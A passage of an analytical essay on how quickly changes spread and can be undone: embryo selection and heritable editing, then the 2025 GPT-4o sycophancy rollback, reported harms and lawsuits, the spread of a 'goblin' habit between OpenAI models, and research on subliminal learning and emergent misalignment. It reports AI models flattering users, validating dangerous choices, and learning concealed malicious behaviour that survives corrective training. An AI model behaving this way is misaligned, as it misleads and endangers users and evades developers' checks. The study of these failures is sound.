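in standard deviations, where *i* depends on the number of embryos and is about 1.54 for ten. If the score predicts 1% of the variation in agreeableness, the gain is about 0.11 standard deviations. This is probably optimistic, because scores for behaviour often predict less well within families than between them.

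A shift of 0.11 is about as small as the difference in agreeableness that the Dunedin study linked to lead, so parents and employers probably wouldn't notice it. Researchers would have two advantages over those who studied lead. Clinics would know exactly which children they had selected, and some of those children would have unselected siblings for comparison. Even so, the first of these children wouldn't be adults for about 20 years. By then, a quarter of the population would have been selected if clinics had selected every baby from the start, or 2.5% if they had selected one in ten.

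When clinics stop selecting, the number of selected people stops growing, but those already born keep their genes for life and pass on some of the effect. If their partners are unselected, their children get about half of a 0.11 shift on average, and their grandchildren a quarter. This persistence is mild, because selection only chooses among combinations of genes that the parents could have passed on anyway.

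A heritable edit changes the embryo's DNA, so it can introduce a variant that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The procedure is therefore possible, but it is far from safe and is illegal in many countries. Editing for character would be harder, because thousands of variants influence behavioural traits, nearly all of them very slightly, and nobody knows which changes would make a child kinder without other effects.

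Edits enter the population through births, at the same slow rate as embryo selection, but the number of people carrying an edit can grow even after clinics stop. Suppose clinics edit both copies of a gene in 1% of one generation and then stop, and these people choose partners without regard to the edit. The edited version makes up 1% of all copies of the gene, so 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of the next generation has at least one edited copy. The share of carriers therefore nearly doubles, then stays about the same unless the edit affects how many children people have. If the edit affects only people with two copies, one person in 10,000 in that next generation will show it, and the other carriers will pass it on without knowing.

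Removing an inherited edit from the population would require carriers to have children by IVF. About half the embryos of a carrier with one edited copy would lack the edit, and a clinic could choose one of those. A carrier with two copies would have no such embryos and would need a second edit, or donated eggs or sperm. Many carriers would refuse, perhaps because they could conceive without help, or because the edit had given them values that made them approve of it. A government could then either leave the edit in the population or control people's reproduction, as American states did when they sterilised patients.

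### Why the slowest route is the hardest to undo

The table compares the routes, assuming that each programme includes everyone it can. The figures for the two genetic routes also assume a stable population in which people live to 80.

| | Drug | Embryo selection | Heritable edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach half the population | roughly 1 to 10 years, with government backing | 40 years | 40 years |
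| First evidence about adult behaviour | weeks to years | about 20 years | about 20 years |
| Unaffected after 20 years | almost nobody | 75% of people | 75% of people |
| After the programme stops | most effects fade in days or weeks | effects last for life and weaken in descendants | effects last for life, and the number of carriers grows |

Genetic changes leave the most people unaffected while evidence comes in, because they can be made only in embryos. For the same reason, the altered children can't have the changes reversed when they grow up. A heritable edit is the worst case. It spreads slowly at first because it spreads only through births, but parents would keep passing it on to their children even after everyone had agreed that it was a mistake.

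An inherited change would need 40 years to reach half the population. If the number of people able to cause a catastrophe doubled every ten years, it would grow sixteenfold in that time. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral bioenhancement is not imminent and that discovering and applying it may take too long. If the danger is as urgent as they think, only a drug could spread fast enough to help, and it would have to reach nearly everyone. Stopping a drug is easy in principle, but in practice someone who isn't taking it must have the authority to stop it, and a compulsory programme with no exemptions would leave no such person.

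## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: released in two days, withdrawn within a week

An update to an AI model can spread even faster than a drug. One example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and praised them whether or not they deserved it.

According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff spent the weekend watching usage figures and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

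The spread time was therefore about two days, the detection delay about three and the correction delay about two. By the time OpenAI noticed the fault, the new version had replaced the old one everywhere in ChatGPT. If the company had released it evenly over 14 days and noticed the fault just as soon, the new version would have reached about a fifth of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

The fault was easy to see. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT praised even people who said they had harmed animals. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.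 OpenAI itself described more serious behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse.

### How the fault arose

OpenAI makes a ChatGPT model by training a base model on good example responses and then using reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a request, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model tends to behave.

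The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that users' ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

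Two changes can be harmless separately but not together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.8. If the ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest reply still wins by 0.68 to 0.62. Now suppose that memory helps the model tailor its flattery to each person, so the users' score for the flattering reply rises to 1. This makes no difference if the ratings don't count, but if they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.68.

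OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. The system prompt may also have contributed. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the correction. The earlier version told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to avoid ungrounded flattery. But OpenAI later said that system prompts influence a model's responses less than training does, so the wording probably wasn't the main cause.

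### Why each check passed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. The first was offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to prepared requests. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave, already discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

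OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with a weapon, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model that praised an ordinary person's bad idea could pass them easily. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made it part of the release process.

The third check was a small A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tried a handful of candidates this way, and that one known inside the company as HH did best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

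The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Accounts of this check differ slightly. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers knew about the unease and released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

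OpenAI later said that releasing the update despite its testers' unease was the wrong decision. In hindsight it clearly was, but we don't know how often the testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way before most releases, their unease was weak evidence, and the company needed a better way to find out what caused it.

### A small group that liked the fault

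The A/B test correctly found that users preferred HH. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring their approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was bound to do well. A larger test group would have measured the same preference more precisely. A longer test might have helped if enough users had grown tired of the praise and then rated the model badly or stopped using it.

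A test group can report a fault only if its members recognize it as one. They will notice a model that is slow, rude or wrong about something they know well, but they may miss flattery, because it affects the judgment the developer is asking them for. Someone who has just read that their business plan is brilliant will find it hard to judge whether the praise was deserved. Users might like other faults just as much, such as a model that always takes their side in a quarrel.

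Several things may explain why users complained as soon as the same version reached everyone. Most users may still have liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and a small fraction of 500 million people can fill social media with examples. Another possible reason is that people were now reading replies written for somebody else, and flattery looks sillier when it is addressed to a stranger. Some users, like the one with the cereal cafe, were also deliberately testing the model. In a small A/B test, people don't know they have a new version and have little reason to compare their conversations.

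Repetition may have mattered too. Goldman says ChatGPT's praise made her feel good until she wondered whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. The published accounts don't show which of these reasons mattered most, but all of the reasons suggest that a developer needs someone other than the flattered user to read the replies. OpenAI's expert testers did this and were the closest thing to unchanged observers in the process, but they couldn't stop the release.

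### The restored version was also sycophantic

OpenAI went back to a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG. GG was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of these. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because GG was better than its predecessor at mathematics, science and coding. A rollback restores a whole version, so OpenAI could not keep these gains and remove the flattery without further training.

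Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, doubted that the rollback had settled the matter. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he argued that the missing tests were only part of the problem and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

OpenAI published measurements of sycophancy three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. On prepared messages that could provoke a bad response, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users, so GPT-4o was still producing them three to four times as often.

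These results leave some doubt about the restored version. OpenAI gave no score for the withdrawn update, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the rollback removed, and "the most recent" GPT-4o may not have been identical to the restored version. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so a good result on a similar score was to be expected. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the new model, welcomes the drop in obvious flattery but warns that training against it could in the long run produce flattery that people don't notice. The public caught the problem with the withdrawn update, but would find a subtler fault harder to catch.

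### The harms that took months to notice

Sycophancy in a single reply was visible at once, but harm to someone who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day was much harder to see. The first signs of it came in March 2025, before HH existed, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

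OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. There had been some evidence of a problem. In late 2024 the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them.

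*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published six months after the rollback, gave OpenAI's first estimates for the whole user population. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, partly the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

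These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of any group of 800 million people will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. The signs are also so rare that small measurement errors can badly distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would by itself produce a figure of 0.1%, which is more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

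Its evidence on how the models responded is more useful. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations for OpenAI found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert outside observers often disagreed about what a good response was. In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. These were conversations that models were likely to get wrong, so the 27% doesn't describe ordinary use. But it shows that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a model that still had serious faults of this kind, before the company had the tests to find them.

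The table compares the obvious flattery of HH with these slower harms.

| | Flattery in HH | Dependence, delusions and distress |
|---|---|---|
| First signs inside OpenAI | testers' unease before release | emails to executives, March 2025 |
| Recognition | 27 April 2025 | gradual, spring to autumn 2025 |
| First correction | new system prompt the same night | GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025 |
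| Later correction | rollback, about 29 April 2025 | GPT-5 updated on 3 October 2025, GPT-4o retired on 13 February 2026 |

### The lawsuits

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths they connect with ChatGPT. Matt and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its argument that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so he had been using an earlier version. Withdrawing HH therefore could not have removed the danger the family describes.

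Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, stopped taking her medication in February 2026 and died about two days later. In a suit filed that October, her parents allege that GPT-4o had planned the reduction in her medication over about 25 days, advised her not to mention it to a doctor, and praised her for refusing a blood test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o was still validating a dangerous decision nine months after the rollback. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happened, or whether a less agreeable model would have answered differently.

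Eight American state attorneys general also announced coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits accuse the company of various illegal activities, many similar to earlier claims against Meta, so they are not only about GPT-4o.

No court has established the families' main claims. The Wan case joined a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in San Francisco waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The litigation could still produce evidence that isn't public, such as when employees learned of particular harms. But OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, so any such evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to withdraw it.

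### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of them protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said that people depended on it for their work or other tasks.

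The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show that some people were intensely attached to GPT-4o but not how common such attachment was. Attachment was also not the only reason for the protest. Lai found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Some of these users might have accepted the change if OpenAI had consulted them or given them more time.

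OpenAI next tried to reduce the risk without removing the model. In September 2025 it began to switch some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even when a user had chosen GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, reports that this switching became part of the dispute too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time did not bring it back.

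People disagree about what the attachment means. Wu argues that a newer model doesn't necessarily replace an old one for people who have built habits around it, and that developers should treat users' experience as evidence when deciding which models to retire. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's opposing concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. An OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

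Both views can be right about different users. A writer who has spent a year learning how to get good drafts from GPT-4o has an ordinary reason to want to keep it. Someone whom GPT-4o has flattered for a year may want to keep it because of the flattery, which is why others want it gone. In that case, their testimony is poor evidence that the model is good for them. Neither the developer nor a researcher can easily tell from a post which kind of user wrote it. Dismissing all attached users as victims would also be wrong, since a company could then ignore any complaint about a product that people liked.

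Longer service seems to have made withdrawal harder. HH was in service for about four days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, but GPT-4o in its various versions had been the default for 451 days when it was removed in August. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours after that removal, found that Japanese- and English-speaking users reacted very differently. It proposes measuring attachment before and during a model's deployment, so that a developer can see when withdrawal is about to become politically or psychologically infeasible. It also recommends keeping the old and new models available together for a short time so that users can compare them. However, anyone the old model was harming would remain exposed for longer.

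### How much rollback achieved

The argument from rollback holds up well for the sharp fault. The defect had reached nearly everyone who used the default model, and OpenAI removed it about two days after recognising it. The company did not have to persuade millions of people to change, or fully understand the cause before acting. By comparison, removing lead from petrol and ending eugenic sterilisation took decades.

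The milder fault lasted much longer. If Altman's post of 27 April counts as recognition that recent updates before HH were also too sycophantic, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default 102 days after that recognition, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 292 days after it. OpenAI had the technical means to withdraw the model the whole time. It kept the model because people valued it for other reasons, at first for its better mathematics and coding, and later because users had become attached to it. In the first section's terms, the correction delay depended on people's willingness to give the model up, and a fast rollback procedure did not make them willing any sooner.

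Rolling back also works only if an earlier version is good enough to return to. A developer that watches only for sudden changes may choose a version with a milder form of the same fault, as OpenAI did. Comparing old and new versions could reveal this, but outsiders can no longer make that comparison for GPT-4o. Wu notes that OpenAI has never offered developers a fixed copy of any version of GPT-4o later than November 2024, and that in February 2026 it removed the version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT.

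Releasing HH more slowly would have exposed fewer people to the flattery, provided that someone was reading the replies critically. It would have done little about the harms that develop more slowly, which had begun under earlier versions and were not yet being measured by the company.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The table sets the main promises of April and May 2025 against later records.

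| Promise | Later record |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept: OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Improve what A/B tests measure | Kept in at least one case: early tests of GPT-5 measured how often responses were sycophantic |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release | Unclear: the published GPT-5 sycophancy results include no score that would have stopped the release |
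| Sometimes let volunteers try a version first and comment on it | Unclear: the published sycophancy results come from prepared tests and A/B tests |
| Give users a choice of personalities | Kept by late 2025 |

The change to A/B testing deals most directly with what went wrong in April. In the early tests of GPT-5, OpenAI measured how many of a random sample of responses were sycophantic, so the result no longer depended on whether users were pleased. This works for a fault that the company already knows to look for, but a different fault that users liked could still get through.

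In October 2025 OpenAI also said it would extend its standard safety tests for future models to slower harms, adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published with that announcement, reports results from new test sets and compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. Outsiders can check these published results against later releases, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself.

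It is harder to tell whether the company changed how it weighs such results against popularity. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. How often people came back each day was also one of the measures on which HH had done best.

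## A habit passed from one OpenAI model to the next, 2025 to 2026

The rollback of the GPT-4o update replaced one version of a model, but a disposition can outlast the version it began in if the developer trains the next model on text that the old one wrote. This seems to have happened with a harmless habit between November 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's models kept bringing goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, such as calling a software bug a gremlin. This changed the models' dispositions but hardly their values. The habit is useful for studying how dispositions pass between models because anyone with the text can count the word "goblin", whereas honesty or flattery is much harder to count.

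### From the first complaints to the cause

The main account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, understandably, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

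The company investigated again after releasing GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, because staff and users were seeing even more creatures in responses. This time it found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The other third of the mentions came from conversations where the user had not chosen Nerdy.

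OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks, with and without creature words, that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher the scores were, but training repeats such comparisons so often that even a slight advantage can add up.

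### How the loop works

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. Some other cause could have raised both rates, and OpenAI doesn't describe a training run without the reward, which would have been a cleaner test. Its explanation is still the most likely one, given how clearly the reward favoured these words.

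The habit could then pass from model to model as follows.

1. OpenAI rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses happen to contain "goblin", so training makes the word more likely along with the style.
3. The model uses the word more often in the responses it generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.
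5. A model trained on these examples uses the word readily from the start, and the reward can then make it more frequent still.

A simple model shows why removing the reward isn't enough to get rid of the habit quickly. Suppose the reward multiplies the frequency of the habit by *r* in each generation, and the next model picks up a fraction *s* of that frequency from the examples. After *n* generations, the frequency has been multiplied by (*rs*)ⁿ. If *r* is 2 and *s* is 0.8, both invented numbers, the habit becomes about four times as common in three generations. If the developer then removes the reward but keeps making examples the same way, *r* falls to 1, and the habit still takes about three generations to halve. To get rid of it faster, the developer also has to clean the examples, which reduces *s*.

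In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in two small open models to find out when a habit spreads beyond the prompt it was learned under. They trained each model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested it under others. When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", one of the models, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. When the training prompt was more distinctive, the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt. They propose that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes the default.

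On this theory, the habit should have stayed mostly within the Nerdy prompt, which was fairly distinctive. But Zhao and colleagues found that a model's earlier training matters. With three particular training prompts, the goblin rate was on average 63.5 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others. When they had first taught the model the habit without any system prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models may already have picked up the habit from their training examples, in which case more reward for Nerdy goblins would have produced more goblins everywhere. The experiment is only a parallel, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit directly by example, in much smaller models.

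After the goblin training, sycophancy that the model learned under a particular prompt also spread more widely, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. A harmless habit could therefore make it easier for a later, more serious fault to spread. Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the spread by penalising changes to the model's default responses during training, which cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. However, the developer has to apply the penalty before knowing which habit will become a problem.

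### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 began to reach ChatGPT users on 23 April, according to the Urdu edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

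The reason was that GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. A search of its fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics as well. Retiring Nerdy had removed a prompt that users could choose, but could not change what GPT-5.5 had learned from the examples.

OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, and they added an instruction against it. The instruction told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Outsiders found this instruction before OpenAI had explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a post of 28 April by Ethan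 Mollick, who assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026), the first users to notice the habit in GPT-5.5 ran the model with OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to autonomous agents.

Each correction dealt with a different part of the problem.

| Correction | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
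| Retiring Nerdy | the prompt behind two-thirds of the mentions | the habit in ordinary responses |
| Removing the reward | later training | existing models and the examples they had written |
| Filtering the training data | the examples for later models | what GPT-5.5 had already learned |
| Instruction in Codex | GPT-5.5's responses in Codex | the habit itself |

The last row is easy to check, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. It is less clear whether the filtering worked, because OpenAI's account has no figures for the next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out ten weeks later.

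### Four months and three releases

The detection delay depends on what counts as recognition. OpenAI knew about the word in November 2025 but did not yet consider it a fault that needed correcting. If recognition came when the company retired Nerdy in mid-March, the delay was about four months. That date is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published when it found the faulty reward. In the retirement notice, a copy of which is on devicebase, it gave only simplifying the options and improving responses as reasons. Recognition came by 29 April at the latest, and if it came that late, the delay was more than five months.

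During those four months OpenAI released versions 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, about one every six weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and GPT-5.4 on 5 March, four weeks apart. GPT-5.5 was already in training. If a fault takes time *D* to recognise and the developer starts training new models at intervals of *G*, about *D*/*G* further models can inherit the fault before anyone cleans the data. With human cohort replacement, a fault that people recognised after four months would still be confined to a single cohort.

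OpenAI could react much faster when it was measuring the problem. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, after less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected more responses with flagged content. But it says no falling test score or jump in a training metric drew attention to the word "goblin", so someone had to find the word odd and ask for a count.

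Frequent releases also leave less time to compare old and new versions. Models generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor appears, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI removed GPT-5, the last main version before the recorded rise, on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March. When OpenAI was tracing the cause, ordinary users could no longer compare GPT-5's and GPT-5.4's answers to the same question. OpenAI presumably kept the files, so it could still make the comparison.

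OpenAI could probably also have rolled back to GPT-5, which didn't have the habit, but the examples its successors had written would have stayed in the training data, where the next model could learn from them. To undo an inherited fault, a developer has to find and remove the examples that passed it on, then retrain every model that learned from them. This is far easier if the developer has recorded which model wrote each example.

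### Traits that leave no visible trace in the data

OpenAI could search its data for goblins, but a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that some traits pass between models through data in which nobody can see them. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely numbers in the right format and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's.

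Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on the experiment, discussed it in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model. This is probably because changing a model's preference for an animal also slightly changes the numbers it produces, and a student with nearly the same internal structure partly recreates the preference when it is trained on those numbers. Successive models from one developer may well share a base model.

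But the effect may not occur in the kind of training that matters most. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found that it depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original model's weights unchanged. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended heavily on the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one.

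This is a serious objection to treating subliminal learning as a common route between model generations, since a developer may well train all the parameters when it builds a new model. But the question remains open, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The effect's dependence on prompts is only partly reassuring, because if a developer trains and deploys a model with the same system prompt, its users get the conditions in which the effect is strongest.

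Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a teacher model can pass on a preference without supplying any text. A student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the teacher, a judge model that preferred one animal, scored them. The student learned only from its own lists and the scores. In 48 set-ups, they compared each student with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and in 17 they established that the student's preference had moved towards its judge's. The effects were small: a typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, which was usually too little to change which animal the student named.

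When a trait passes through a judge's scores, the developer has no suspicious examples to filter out. The risk would be greatest for a developer that uses an existing model to judge its successor. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so such a judge might help, though it could have faults of its own.

### What corrective training leaves behind

A developer that finds a fault late may try to train it away with good examples. Evans's group tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They first fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. This is known to make a model malicious or deceptive on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and asked it eight open-ended questions,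 such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each.

After retraining on the full 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time. With a system prompt that asked for answers as Python code, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The questions were the same and had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the training data that had first made the model misaligned. The 0.41% is only about ten of roughly 2,400 answers, collected across three training runs. This is evidence that retraining removed most of the misalignment but that some survived.

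The evidence is stronger for models that learned from good and bad examples together, as happens when a developer misses some of the faulty examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

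These researchers planted the faults deliberately, in far higher concentrations than a developer would normally let through. But a developer checking for such a fault after trying to remove it would probably ask ordinary questions, get good answers and conclude that it was gone. To find what remained, the developer would have to test the model with prompts that resembled the original bad examples, which is difficult without knowing which examples were bad. With the goblins, OpenAI knew which word and which personality to look for.

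### Whether a fault in values would be easier to find

In some ways people should notice a fault in values sooner than an odd word. Developers already test for dangerous advice and dishonesty, but nobody had a test for goblins. Users also have more reason to complain about a malicious answer than a whimsical one, and OpenAI would be very unlikely to have waited four months if praise of violence had risen by 175%. A broad fault appears in many kinds of conversation, so people have many chances to notice it. Evans told Qureshi that in current models such a fault often shows in the reasoning they write before an answer. In one case, a misaligned model wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans doubts that this reasoning will remain a reliable sign.

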